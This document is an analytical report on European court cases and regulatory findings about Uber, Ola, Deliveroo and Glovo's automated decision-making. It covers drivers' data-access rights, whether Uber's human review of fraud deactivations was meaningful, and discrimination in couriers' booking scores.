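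Sweden's data protection authority applied a comparable standard when it fined Klarna, a payments company and bank, in March 2022. Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data used in its automated credit decisions. According to Mike, the authority held that Klarna also had to state which circumstances would always lead it to refuse credit. Under that standard, a ride-hailing company would have to tell drivers which patterns of behaviour always lead to a deduction or a block.

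### How the companies' own documents helped the drivers

Ola had stated in its privacy policy that it used automated decision-making, including profiling, without human intervention, but only where its services or a contract required it. WageIndicator's summary of the appeal cites this policy but attributes it to Uber, apparently by mistake, since the case was against Ola.

Ola had written this passage to show that its automated decisions were lawful, but the wording made it harder for the company to deny that it took any. A company needs the contract exception only if its decisions fall under Article 22, and it must explain the logic of those decisions.

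In a privacy notice it used during the litigation, Uber listed dynamic pricing, matching and ratings under automated decision-making. It also said that matching could depend on a driver's "likelihood to accept a trip", judged from past behaviour. A driver would not expect this from Uber's usual description of batched matching, which emphasises shorter waits.

Uber also issued guidance notes to explain the data files it sent to drivers. The notes helped in a dispute about vagueness, because a driver could ask by name for any category that appeared in the notes but not in the files. In December 2023 the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in its *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) that Uber had supplied the notes only in English, which made them less useful to drivers who couldn't read it.

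Admissions like these are fairly strong evidence that a system exists and of what kind of data it uses. But lawyers often draft privacy notices broadly enough to cover future plans, so a notice that a company "may" use past behaviour in matching does not prove that it did so in a particular city or year.

### What the companies disclosed afterwards

WageIndicator reports that the Court of Appeal gave Uber one month to comply after receiving the order, with penalty payments if it did not. A court set €584,000 in penalties in October 2023, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's figures indicate that this money went to two drivers in the deactivation case. That ruling therefore does not establish whether Uber gave the six drivers in the access case what it owed them.

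The weights for Uber's dispatch and pricing do not seem to have become public. Uber's page about matching names several factors but gives no weights, so it covers about half of what the Court of Appeal required. Uber and Ola may have told the drivers more in private. The orders covered only the people who had sued, and neither company had to publish its answers, so even with full compliance, other drivers would have learned the answers only if the winners shared them.

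WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of a 2026 class action against Uber, alleges that drivers still do not know exactly which data Uber uses, what it concludes from them, or how those conclusions affect their pay and the trips they are offered. The foundation is suing on behalf of people who have driven for Uber in seven European countries since December 2020. It is seeking damages, and Uber has a strong interest in disputing its allegations. Still, if Uber had published an explanation with weights in the three years since the appeal, it could use that explanation to answer much of the claim.

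Drivers have had more success obtaining their trip records. WIE International collected records of completed trips through access requests and gave them to Oxera, an economics consultancy, which used them to estimate how drivers' hourly earnings had changed.

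## Whether people really reviewed Uber's deactivations

The third Amsterdam lawsuit concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for fraud. Three were in Britain and one was in Portugal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Uber agreed that software had flagged the drivers but said its employees had then made the decision. Most of the case depended on whether this was true, because the drivers would be entitled to an explanation only if the decision had been solely automated.

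### The process as Uber described it

Uber described two stages. Software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to look for many kinds of fraud, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the appeal by the law firm BDK Advokati. If the software found a possible fraud, it alerted Uber's Operational Risk team in Kraków, and it could also temporarily block the driver's account.

The Kraków staff then investigated. Internal protocols required them to look beyond the software's output for other facts that might confirm or rule out fraud. They also drew on their own knowledge and experience, according to the law firm De Clercq. Two employees had to agree before Uber permanently closed an account, so in theory either one could prevent the closure.

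Uber's privacy notice fits poorly with the claim that two people decided every case. BDK Advokati reports that the notice in force at the time gave the deactivation of users found to have committed fraud as an example of automated decision-making, though Uber may have used that phrase loosely.

Each of the four drivers received a message saying that Uber had closed his account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one, driver 3 in BDK Advokati's numbering, learned from the message what he had supposedly done. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) mentions accusations of irregular trips and of using software to manipulate the app. The post conflates two lawsuits, but these accusations appear to belong to the four drivers' case. Uber later told another of the four that it had suspected him of collecting cancellation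 fees dishonestly. A driver who is told only that he committed fraud can't defend himself, because he doesn't know which trips he has to explain.

### Two rulings in 2021, neither of which tested the review

The Amsterdam District Court ruled on Uber's deactivations twice in early 2021 and came to opposite conclusions.

The earlier ruling concerned six other drivers, five British and one Dutch according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to Hiessl's *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2022), the same coalition of drivers' groups was behind both lawsuits, and Uber neither responded to the six drivers' suit nor appeared in court. On 24 February the court declared that the six dismissals were "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" and ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers.

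A Dutch court grants an undefended claim unless it looks unlawful or unfounded, so this default judgment is not evidence of how Uber's software behaved. The court could have made the same order even if employees had carefully reviewed each driver's case. The wording also looks formulaic. The passage that UK Human Rights Blog quotes annuls Uber's automated decisions about breaches of its terms "and/or" fraud "and/or" the end of the contract "and/or" the deactivation. A court that had looked into each dismissal would have known which of these had happened.

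Uber said it had only just heard of the case and called the judgment "automatic and not considered", a fair description of a default judgment. UNLEASH (2021) reported that Uber planned to contest the judgment. Uber had told the broadcaster ITV that it never deactivates an account without a human examining the algorithm's decision.

On 11 March the court decided the four drivers' case. This time Uber appeared, described the team in Kraków and won on the main point. The drivers argued that their deactivations were automated, but they did not contest Uber's description of the team's work, so the court accepted it. The description was hard for them to dispute because they had no access to the team's files. In a press release about the March rulings, partly reproduced by DP Tribune, the drivers' side objected that workers had to prove they had been subject to automated decisions before they could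 demand transparency about them.

The following month, Gellert and colleagues called the case "clear-cut" because a whole team had made the decisions. That was a sensible reading of the facts in the judgment, but Uber was their only source.

WageIndicator reports that in March the court ordered Uber to show two of the four drivers the personal data behind its decision, because Uber had never specified what fraud these two had committed. They could then check whether the data was correct, but the court did not require Uber to explain how the software had assessed it.

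### What Uber failed to show on appeal

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held Uber to the EU data protection authorities' test of meaningful human involvement. According to Hiessl's survey of European cases, this meant that reviewers had to be qualified and consider all the relevant information. In *Should we ban automated decisions?*, Adams-Prassl (2025) reprints the authorities' guidelines, under which companies cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement".

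The court also made it easier for the drivers to prove their case by requiring only a credible initial case that no human had been involved. Uber then had to rebut it with more detailed evidence than a party normally needs. Hiessl considers this important because workers rarely know how a company reviews its decisions, but they usually know whether anyone heard their side before deciding. The rule pushed Uber to produce its records, since it would lose if it withheld them.

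Uber repeated that its staff in Kraków had manually investigated every case. According to WageIndicator's summary of the appeal, the court replied that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The two summaries of the judgment mention several gaps in Uber's evidence:

- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions about drivers 1, 2 and 4.
- The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these three drivers or given them a chance to respond.
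- Uber gave no examples of drivers whom the team had contacted after a warning and a temporary block, and whose accounts it had then kept open or closed on the basis of the conversation.
- Uber gave no figures for how often this happened.

Under the court's test, Uber also had to show that the reviewers were qualified and authorized to overrule the software. Internal protocols are weak proof of this because they describe what employees are supposed to do.

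Driver 3 lost because the court found it plausible enough that a person had really intervened. Here too, the court relied on an undisputed statement, this time Uber's that it had interviewed him before closing his account. An interview is better evidence than a protocol because it gives the reviewer information that the software didn't have, but it doesn't prove that the interviewer could have changed the outcome.

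| | Drivers 1, 2 and 4 | Driver 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's message | Fraud, with no details | Fraud, with the behaviour that led to the decision |
| Contact before permanent deactivation | No evidence of any | An interview |
| Solely automated, according to the District Court (2021)? | No | No |
| Solely automated, according to the Court of Appeal (2023)? | Yes | No |
| Right to an explanation of the software's logic (2023)? | Yes | No |

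Summaries of this ruling conflict. WageIndicator's summary concludes that all the cases involved meaningful human intervention, which contradicts its own account of the court's reasoning and the accounts by BDK Advokati and Hiessl. The judgment's official number is ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793, which Metikoš cites for the refusal of one driver's request. WageIndicator gives the number ending in 796, which belongs to the separate case over access to Uber's data.

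The court's ruling on temporary blocks may affect more drivers. The District Court had found that a block for suspected fraud was not significant enough to fall under Article 22. The Court of Appeal disagreed, according to Hiessl, because such decisions determine whether someone can make a living as a driver at all. A company that has people review permanent closures can therefore still violate Article 22 when its software cuts off a driver's income while he waits for the review.

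### Did the court find that the review was a sham?

Several accounts of the ruling overstate what the court found. Eurofound (2023) says the court found that the reviews "are only a symbolic act". Turner (2023), a London barrister, writes that the court found "on the facts" that they were little more than symbolic. According to WageIndicator, the court held only that Uber had not shown the reviews to be more than symbolic, and BDK Advokati likewise describes a lack of explanation and evidence.

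The three drivers won either way, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to know what happened in Kraków. The reported reasoning is based on what Uber left out, and it includes no evidence that employees clicked through cases without reading them.

Uber's failure to give the court totals from its reviews is still informative, because it had the records, knew from the drivers' appeal that they disputed the review, and stood to lose the case. Its usual reason for secrecy, that fraudsters would exploit the details, hardly applies to totals. If Uber had said, for example, that the team had cleared 140 of 2,000 flagged drivers, nobody could have used those numbers to cheat. The likeliest explanations are that the numbers would have looked bad or that Uber had never collected them, in which case its managers couldn't have known how well the review worked either. A less damaging possibility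 is that Uber's lawyers thought a description of the review would be enough because it had been enough in 2021.

The ruling is fairly good evidence that Uber couldn't document a meaningful review of three drivers' cases. It is much weaker evidence about the thousands of other cases such a team might handle, especially since the court accepted that Uber had interviewed one of the four drivers.

### The penalties, and Uber's reply

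The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions to drivers 1, 2 and 4. Three drivers, presumably the same ones, later returned to the District Court to complain that Uber had not done so. On 5 October 2023 Judge R.A. Dudok van Heel agreed with two of them, one from Britain and one from Portugal. Uber owed them €584,000, which was €4,000 a day for 146 days, and the sum would grow until it complied.

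According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release by the drivers' union, Uber had told these two drivers more about the human review but nothing about the automated part. It also argued again that the decisions had not been automated, although it had already lost that argument on appeal. The judge refused to cap the penalties and speculated that Uber might be "deliberately" withholding information to avoid revealing its business and revenue model.

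The third driver lost because Uber had given him a real explanation. That explanation is also the most detailed public description of one of Uber's fraud rules. According to TechCrunch's *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023), the rule used the number of cancelled trips that earned the driver a cancellation fee in a given period, the number of trips he completed, and the ratio between the two. He had collected a disproportionate number of cancellation fees in a short time, so the software flagged possible fraud.

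The driver also wanted to know the ratio at which Uber's software flags someone. Uber replied that disclosing it would make "fraud with impunity to just below that ratio childishly easy", and the judge agreed. Uber has a point, because if the software flagged drivers at 30 fees per 100 completed trips, a dishonest driver who knew this could stop at 29. But an honest driver who doesn't know the limit can't tell whether he was far above it or two unlucky evenings pushed him just over.

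The rule also shows why a review would be useful. A driver who often waits outside nightclubs may collect many cancellation fees because his passengers are drunk and get into the wrong car. He has the same ratio as a driver who accepts trips and avoids the passengers, but someone who looked at the times, places and messages could probably tell them apart. No court in this litigation had decided by then whether any of the drivers had committed fraud.

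Uber's spokesperson told TechCrunch that specially trained Trust and Safety teams had reviewed the accounts the software flagged, that this was "standard practice", and that the court had confirmed that people carried out the review. But the October dispute was about the automated flags that had triggered the reviews. The reply may also be true without helping Uber much, because the Court of Appeal had doubted whether the reviews made any difference, and an employee can review an account by just reading the flag and confirming it.

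Two public bodies have since criticised Uber's deactivations. According to the OECD, the Dutch National Contact Point, which handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, concluded in May 2025 that they fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and grievance procedures. According to the CNIL, the Dutch regulator found in the decision imposing its 2026 fine that no human intervened in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud.

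### When a person relies on a score

The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling on credit scores makes it harder for a company to defend itself by pointing to a person at the end of the process. A score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract, so it still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a bank employee signs every refusal.

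Uber's fraud signal resembles such a score, and closing an account terminates a contract. The comparison isn't exact because the ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, whereas Uber's signal went to its own staff. An earlier opinion in the same case, by one of the court's advocates general, is closer to the situation in Kraków. According to Hiessl, under that opinion a decision counts as fully automated if internal guidelines virtually force an employee to approve the algorithm's conclusion. Protocols like those Uber cited as evidence of human judgement could therefore count against a company if they leave its staff too little room to disagree.

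Transport for London, which licenses private hire drivers, similarly withdrew licences when operators, mostly Uber, reported that drivers had committed fraud, for example by letting unlicensed people use their accounts. According to Hiessl, it did so without investigating further, and in 2021 courts ordered it to give several licences back. Losing a licence did more damage than being deactivated, because a driver without one can't work for any platform.

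Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, thinks SCHUFA has added to the confusion about Article 22. One difficulty is that the court gave no numerical threshold for "strongly". A lender that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores may just be following the score, or it may have reviewed each applicant carefully and usually reached the same conclusion.

Adams-Prassl also doubts that a general ban on automated decisions is a good idea, because human intervention can be counterproductive. He cites Crootof, Kaminski and Price on the "MABA-MABA trap", the mistaken assumption that a person and a machine working together will combine the strengths of both. A tired reviewer might clear a driver who committed fraud, or confirm a flag that a better program would not have raised. Adams-Prassl would prefer rules for particular settings, such as a ban on automating the termination of employment contracts.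 He would also involve workers in designing systems, let them challenge individual decisions, and regularly review how each system performs as a whole.

Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive is a rule of the narrower kind. It requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. This avoids arguments about whether a decision was "solely" automated or whether a temporary block is significant. But the rule provides no way to verify that a human being took the decision, and a platform could still pay someone to approve automated decisions without reviewing them.

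### What would show that the reviewers mattered

If reviewers have any influence, they must sometimes disagree with the software, so a company that claims human oversight should be able to produce records of those disagreements and the reasons for them. The Court of Appeal looked for similar evidence from Uber, in the form of examples and numbers. But the reversal rate, the share of flags that reviewers overturn, is easy to misread.

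Suppose a company's software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud in a month. Two employees review each case, and the 2,000 reviews take 100 hours of staff time, or three minutes each. The reviewers clear 20 drivers, a reversal rate of 2%, and close the accounts of the other 980.

A critic would say that the reviewers approve almost everything. The company would say that the software is almost always right. To compare these claims, let *e* be the share of flags that are wrong and *d* the share of wrong flags that the reviewers catch. If they never clear a driver who is guilty, the reversal rate is *e* × *d*. It comes to 2% if *e* is 0.02 and *d* is 1, but also if *e* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.1:

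| | Accurate software, careful reviewers | Inaccurate software, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent drivers flagged | 20 | 200 |
| Innocent drivers cleared | 20 | 20 |
| Innocent drivers who lose their accounts | 0 | 180 |
| Reversal rate | 2% | 2% |

The time spent on each case helps a little in judging whether a person really reviewed it. If a file contains 20 suspicious trips, a reviewer with three minutes has nine seconds for each and can't phone the driver. That would be worrying in a case about cancellation fees, where the explanation may depend on what happened at the kerb, but three minutes might be enough if the driver had uploaded someone else's licence. Long reviews also prove little, since a person can spend half an hour on a file and still defer to the software.

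The value of a rule that two people must agree, like Uber's, depends on whether they work independently. Suppose each reviewer alone would catch 80% of wrong flags. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so together they catch 96%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's conclusion and always accepts it, they still catch only 80%. Records of how often the two disagreed before settling on a decision would help to distinguish these situations. If they never disagreed in 1,000 cases, the second review probably added nothing.

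A high reversal rate is easier to interpret. If the reviewers had cleared 300 of the 1,000 drivers, nobody could reasonably call their work symbolic, although either the software would be making many mistakes or the reviewers would be letting fraudsters go. Even the 20 reversals in the example, if the company could document them, would show that its employees had the authority to overrule the software and sometimes did so. That evidence might have satisfied the Court of Appeal, but the company would have it in both columns of the table, including the one in which 180 innocent drivers lose their accounts.

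Someone has to check the cases that the reviewers did not reverse to find out which column describes the company. An independent investigator could take a random 100 of the 980 closed accounts, read the full files and talk to the drivers. She should find no innocent drivers if the software was accurate and the reviewers were careful, and about 18 if the software was less accurate and the reviewers were careless. She could also add false flags to the files of drivers she knew were innocent, and count how many the reviewers cleared before anyone closed an account. Careful reviewers would clear nearly all of them, while the careless ones in the example would clear about one in ten.

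## The Bologna Deliveroo ruling and the burden of proof

Uber lost the appeal over three of its drivers in 2023 because it could not rebut a credible claim that nobody had really reviewed their cases. A court in Bologna had ruled against Deliveroo, a British food delivery company, for a similar reason more than two years earlier. The Italian case was brought under discrimination law, which explicitly shifts the burden of proof to the defendant, and the workers' side won without seeing any code.

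Three Bologna unions in the CGIL confederation sued Deliveroo in December 2019. Filcams represents service workers, Filt represents transport workers, and NIdiL represents workers in non-standard jobs. Judge Chiara Zompì ruled for them on 31 December 2020.

### How couriers booked their hours

Deliveroo's Italian couriers could get work by logging in on the spot if their zone had room, or by reserving sessions in advance through a calendar called self-service booking. The unions objected to the calendar. The order, Tribunale di Bologna (2021), describes how it worked, and the two sides agreed on most of the description.

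Every Monday, the calendar for the following week opened in three stages. The 15% of couriers with the best scores could book from 11:00, the next 25% from 15:00 and everyone else from 17:00. The later groups could book only the slots that earlier groups had left.

Deliveroo grouped couriers by two scores, reliability and participation, which it calculated over each courier's last 14 days of work. A courier's reliability score fell if she booked a session and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. The app checked her location and let her log in only from inside the zone she had booked. Her participation score depended on how often she was available between 20:00 and 22:00 from Friday to Sunday, when customers ordered the most food.

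Couriers could cancel a session without penalty at least 24 hours ahead. The effect of cancelling later was one of the few facts in dispute. Deliveroo told the court that couriers could cancel up to the start of a session without affecting their scores, but it warned couriers on its website that a late cancellation might lower them.

The press and the unions called the booking system "Frank". Wray's *Italian Union Hails Court Victory over 'Discriminatory' Deliveroo Algorithm* reported that Tania Scacchetti of the CGIL celebrated the ruling by saying a judge had found Frank to be blind. But Deliveroo told the court that Frank was its dispatch algorithm and had nothing to do with the scores. The ruling covers only the booking system, so it is not evidence of how Deliveroo chose a courier for each order.

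### What a strike or a fever could cost

Deliveroo never disclosed its formula, so this example assumes that reliability is the share of booked sessions a courier attended. Suppose a city has 100 couriers, of whom 15 book at 11:00 and 25 at 15:00. One courier booked 20 one-hour sessions over her last 14 working days and attended them all, which puts her in 12th place.

On Saturday she joins a strike and misses two evening sessions. Once these replace two older sessions in the calculation, she has attended 18 out of 20, and her reliability is 90%. Her participation may fall too, because both sessions were at peak time. If she drops to 30th place, she has to wait until 15:00 to book.

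Antonio Prisco, a courier who testified for the unions, had been in all three groups. In his experience, a courier could book as many as 40 hours in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third, where he sometimes found nothing. By his figures, the striker in the example would lose two hours' pay on Saturday and could then book at least 23 fewer hours for a later week.

A courier who wakes up on Saturday with a fever has also missed the 24-hour deadline. If she stays in bed without cancelling, she loses as much reliability as the striker. She may lose less by cancelling before the session starts, but Saturday still counts as one of her 14 days, and she has done no peak-time work on it.

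A courier's score could take a long time to recover. If missed sessions count until the courier has worked 14 more days, someone who works six days a week clears them in a little over two weeks, while someone who can find work on only one day a week needs 14 weeks. De Petris (2024), in *Il potenziale discriminatorio multifattoriale dell’algoritmo di Glovo*, describes the same problem: couriers with low scores can't book the shifts that would raise their scores, so the system gradually pushes them out.

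Because each group was a fixed percentage of couriers, a strike's effect on strikers' rankings also depended on how many people joined it. If all 100 couriers missed the same number of sessions, their ranking would stay roughly the same. If only ten of the top 15 went on strike, couriers who kept working could take their places. Small strikes would therefore have hurt strikers' rankings the most, although the unions do not seem to have made this argument.

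### Why the unions did not need the code

Italian law bans discrimination over access to work on grounds that include religion, personal beliefs, disability and age. In January 2020 Italy's highest court had held that "personal beliefs" cover trade union activity, so the unions could treat a penalty for striking as discrimination. The ban also protects self-employed couriers, so the unions did not have to prove that Deliveroo's couriers were employees, the question that took up much of the British and Dutch litigation. *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) suggests that discrimination law may be more effective at protecting workers whose legal status is in doubt.

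The unions needed only to present facts, statistical or otherwise, that suggested discrimination, because the burden of proof in discrimination cases then shifts to the company. In a claim of indirect discrimination, where the complaint is that a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage, the company can still win by showing that the rule serves a legitimate aim and that its means are appropriate and necessary.

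Santagata de Castro explains in *Antidiscrimination Law in the Italian Courts* that intention is not a condition of liability under EU discrimination law. This spared the unions the difficult task of proving that Deliveroo meant any harm. They alleged that the company had introduced priority booking just as couriers began to strike in 2017 and 2018, but the judge did not need to decide whether the timing was deliberate.

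Most of the facts the unions needed were in documents that Deliveroo had written for its couriers. On its website, Deliveroo told couriers that missing a booked session would hurt their scores and that those in a priority group had a better chance of getting the sessions they wanted. Its standard contract stated that availability during booked sessions, "if not cancelled in advance", could give a courier preference in later bookings. Deliveroo had good reason to describe these incentives accurately, since couriers could respond to them only if they understood them.

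Prisco also testified about how many hours the priority was worth. He said that in July his reliability had fallen from 86% to 81% after he cancelled some weekend sessions late, and that this had moved him from the second group to the third. NIdiL CGIL's *Controvento. Manuale operativo Rider* (2026), a handbook by one of the unions that sued, names him as an activist, so he was hardly neutral. But Deliveroo's only witness, Martino Madelli, agreed with him on the main points, testifying that couriers in the first group had more choice of sessions and that a courier who logged in more than 15 minutes late lost reliability.

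Madelli was less consistent about late cancellations. He first said that they did not affect reliability, then explained that the day of a late cancellation became one of the 14 used in the calculation, and finally accepted that this could occasionally lower a courier's participation score. That contradicts Prisco, who said that his own reliability had fallen. The judge did not have to decide which of them was right, because a courier could lose her place if either score fell.

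### What Deliveroo left out

Deliveroo never told the court how it calculated the scores. The judge held that the company had to prove this, if only because it had the information. She wrote that without the formula she could not examine the effect of late cancellations more closely.

However, the judge stopped short of a full adverse inference, which would have treated Deliveroo's silence as proof of the unions' claim. Without the formula, Deliveroo's denial had no support, and she found against the company based on its contract, its website and the testimony of both witnesses. The finding is therefore stronger than one based on silence alone, because it would stand even if Deliveroo had an innocent reason for withholding the formula.

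She drew her most important inference from something Deliveroo did reveal. According to Madelli, under its internal procedures the company considered the reason for an absence in only two cases: an accident that kept a courier from working consecutive shifts, and a crash of the site. Staff could then run a program that "simulated" attendance, so that the courier kept her previous scores.

Deliveroo had said its system had no information on why couriers missed sessions, and the unions had called it blind. Madelli's evidence showed that the company could correct the scores when it wanted to. The judge concluded that Deliveroo had consciously chosen to ignore strikes, illness and the care of a sick child. Without Madelli's testimony, the company might have argued that excusing some absences was impractical.

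Deliveroo also argued that a striker could protect her score by logging in and then refusing every order, but she would have had to travel to her zone to log in, which the judge considered incompatible with a strike. A striker who cancelled a day ahead would have given Deliveroo time to replace her. The company also pointed out that couriers could log in on the spot without using the calendar. Prisco testified that he had never found a free session that way, but Madelli thought it unlikely, though possible, that bookings would fill a whole zone.

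To justify the rule, Deliveroo argued that a client may record the hours that self-employed workers book and fail to work, without having to consider their reasons, and that early cancellation freed sessions for other couriers. The judge accepted that Deliveroo could encourage people to cancel early. She objected that a courier with a legally protected reason had no way to have her absence excused, and Deliveroo offered only general statements to explain why this was necessary.

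### Was anyone actually harmed?

The judge found that Deliveroo's scoring treated nearly all absences alike, that missing a booked session lowered a courier's reliability score, and that couriers with lower scores had fewer sessions to choose from. The judge concluded from this that the system could disadvantage strikers.

The order does not establish how many strikers lost their place in a group, or how much work they lost as a result. Prisco's drop to the third group is the only individual case in the order with figures. It depends on his own account, and he did not say he had cancelled because of a strike or an illness. His estimates of 40, 15 or two hours a week also reflect only his own experience, although the company's website supports the general pattern.

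Deliveroo's general manager in Italy, Matteo Sarzana, emphasised this gap, saying that "not a single case of objective and real discrimination emerged" at trial, according to *Italy*, a summary by the IOE, an international employers' organisation. Fava, an employment lawyer, makes a similar criticism in *L'ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell'algoritmo* (2021), and adds that no courier had brought a claim over the scores while Deliveroo was using them.

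In law, indirect discrimination covers rules that *can* put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The EU's Court of Justice had also held that discrimination does not require an identifiable victim. Italian law lets unions sue on their own behalf when they can't identify the people affected, and the judge ruled that the unions did not have to show that any of Deliveroo's couriers were members. Carlo De Marchis, a lawyer for the unions, told the press that the verdict was "even more disruptive" because the case was not about a particular courier, so it applied to all couriers.

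This answers the objection in law, but Sarzana was right about the evidence. It is clear without statistics that a rule taking points from everyone who misses a session will take points from strikers. But whether the loss moves them into a lower group is an empirical question, since a courier at the top of the first group might miss a session and still book at 11:00 the next Monday.

Deliveroo was in the best position to show whether striking had affected couriers' booking groups. It could have checked which groups couriers were in before and after a strike, both for those who missed booked sessions that day and for those who worked. If the strikers had stayed in the same groups, that evidence would have been a strong defence.

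Even those figures might have understated the harm. Silvia Simoncini, an official of one of the unions, testified that couriers were reluctant to strike because they expected to lose future work as well as a day's pay. She was reporting what couriers had told her, and her union had an interest in the case. But if she was right, the scores had discouraged couriers from striking, so there would be few penalised strikers to count. The absence of complaints that Fava mentions could therefore mean either that the system did no harm or that it succeeded in frightening couriers.

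### The award, and a system that no longer existed

On 2 November 2020, before the ruling, Deliveroo stopped using the scores to decide when couriers could book shifts. The company told the court eight days later and asked the judge to end the case as pointless. She refused because Deliveroo still denied having discriminated and because the unions wanted a declaration and damages.

Deliveroo had already stopped the practice at issue, so the judge could not order it to stop. IOE's summary is therefore wrong to report that the court ordered the company to modify its algorithm. The judge ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling on its website and in its frequently asked questions, and to pay for an extract in *La Repubblica*, a national newspaper. She also awarded the unions €50,000, partly as a deterrent, plus €7,254 in legal fees.

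Accounts of what happened afterwards conflict. According to NIdiL's handbook, the Bologna Court of Appeal upheld the 2020 order on 14 December 2023. WageIndicator's *Deliveroo convicted of anti-union behaviour* (2023) reports a ruling by the same court that month on a different issue, Deliveroo's threat to dismiss couriers who did not accept a collective agreement with a different union. It is unclear whether a higher court has reviewed the finding about the scores.

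Carinci, in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell’ordinamento italiano*, calls bans on discrimination a powerful way to make employers open up their algorithms. The rule on proof gave Deliveroo a reason to explain its scores, because it was likely to lose if it didn't. But Deliveroo lost and still kept the formula secret. It paid about €57,000 and got some bad publicity, which may well be cheaper for a multinational than disclosure. Shifting the burden of proof can help workers win without evidence of how an algorithm works, but it doesn't guarantee that they will get that evidence.

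### Asking Glovo for the weights

In 2022 an Italian law known as the Transparency Decree began to require employers to tell workers and the most representative unions about automated systems that affect hiring, the organisation of work, monitoring and evaluation. This gave unions a more direct way to get this information. If a company refused, they could use a fast procedure against "anti-union conduct" that dates from 1970.

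NIdiL's handbook summarises the resulting cases. It comes from the winning side, so its comments on the cases' historic importance deserve some caution, but De Petris confirms the main 2023 rulings.

| Court and date | Company | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Palermo, 31 March 2023 | Uber Eats | The company must give a union information about its automated systems |
| Palermo, 20 June 2023 | Glovo | The company has 15 days to give the unions detailed information |
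| Turin, 5 August 2023 | Glovo | The company's documents are too vague, and it must supply the required information |
| Palermo, 17 November 2023 | Glovo | Three of the criteria for scoring couriers are discriminatory |
| Palermo, 15 December 2025 | Glovo | The court rejects Glovo's challenge to the June 2023 order |

Glovo's Italian company, Foodinho, told the Tribunale di Torino (2023) that the procedure protected only employees and that its couriers were self-employed. The courts in Palermo and Turin disagreed, and both held that Glovo could not cite trade secrets to withhold the information when fundamental rights were at stake.

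The June order required Glovo to explain the logic of dispatch, scoring and disconnection, along with the main parameters, their weights and how they interacted. Glovo also had to describe the systems' accuracy and their potential for discrimination. The unions had first asked for the information in December 2022. Glovo handed over some of it only after they sued, and did not accept that they had a right to it.

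In May 2023, while this case was under way, the Italian government narrowed the duty to fully automated systems. Companies can therefore try to avoid the duty by arguing that people made the decisions, as Uber had done when it tried to avoid explaining its own.

### The second discrimination case

The Tribunale di Palermo (2023) described the June proceedings as essentially preparatory to the discrimination case that the same unions brought against Glovo later that year. Glovo gave its couriers an "excellence score" based on customer reviews, the number of deliveries in the past 28 days, work around dinner time on weekends and holidays, and absences from booked sessions. Couriers with higher scores could book sessions earlier, much as at Deliveroo.

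Like the Bologna unions, the Palermo unions named no victims. Glovo replied that a court needed concrete facts, perhaps statistics, and could not rule on abstract violations. Judge Fabio Montalto held that the unions did not have to show that harm had already happened, but that a claim would fail if the company's conduct had no real capacity to harm anyone.

Glovo also argued that the score affected only which sessions a courier could book, not how many orders she received, and that few sessions ever filled up. Montalto answered that choosing one's hours before others is itself an advantage, and that by Glovo's own account some sessions did fill up. He also found Glovo's defence inconsistent. The company said it penalised absences to protect other couriers who wanted to work, but an absent courier can keep someone else from working only if sessions fill up.

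The judge found that rewarding frequent deliveries and dinner-time work disadvantaged some couriers because of their age, a disability or family responsibilities. The dinner-time criterion also disadvantaged Jews who observe the Sabbath. According to NIdiL, he also held that the penalty for absences discriminated against strikers but rejected a claim that Glovo's facial recognition discriminated by geographical origin. He awarded the unions €40,000. Because Glovo was still using the score, he could also order it to stop discriminating and, after consulting the unions, to draw up a plan to remove the effects.

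Glovo might have done better if it had explained why its business needed the score. Montalto acknowledged that a company's organisational needs can deserve protection, but Glovo did not identify any and insisted that the score was meant to benefit the couriers. Deliveroo had made much the same mistake in Bologna. Neither ruling therefore shows how a court would respond to good evidence that penalising absences keeps food deliveries on time.

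### Two and a half years later

Glovo challenged the June 2023 order and argued that it had since given the unions the information they were owed. On 15 December 2025 the Palermo court found that it had not. According to NIdiL, Glovo still had not told the unions how much each parameter counted towards a courier's score, how the parameters interacted, or whether some could outweigh the others. The court did not require the mathematical formula, but it held that a general description was not enough.

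This is close to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's order that Uber disclose factors and their weights but not its source code. The weights would let the unions calculate how far a missed session lowers a courier's score, which they couldn't do in Bologna. They still couldn't calculate how many places she would lose in the ranking.

Glovo may have changed the system in the meantime. According to NIdiL's summary of a Milan case about protecting couriers from heat, the company introduced a "free login" system in May 2025. The judge found that it still tracked couriers' locations and matched them with orders by algorithm. If booking priority matters less under free login, the weights that the unions first requested in December 2022 will mostly explain how Glovo used to distribute work.

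## What regulators found when they inspected the systems

Glovo's unions spent three years asking the company to describe its scoring system, but a data protection authority can examine such a system directly. Article 58 of the GDPR lets the authority order a company to hand over any necessary information, audit how the company handles personal data, and enter the company's premises to access its computers.

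### What an inspector can do that a claimant can't

A driver's access request returns only that driver's data, but inspectors can ask for data about everyone, compare the database with the privacy notice, and question the staff who run the software. Unlike the Amsterdam drivers, inspectors don't have to know in advance what records exist, because they can look through the database themselves.

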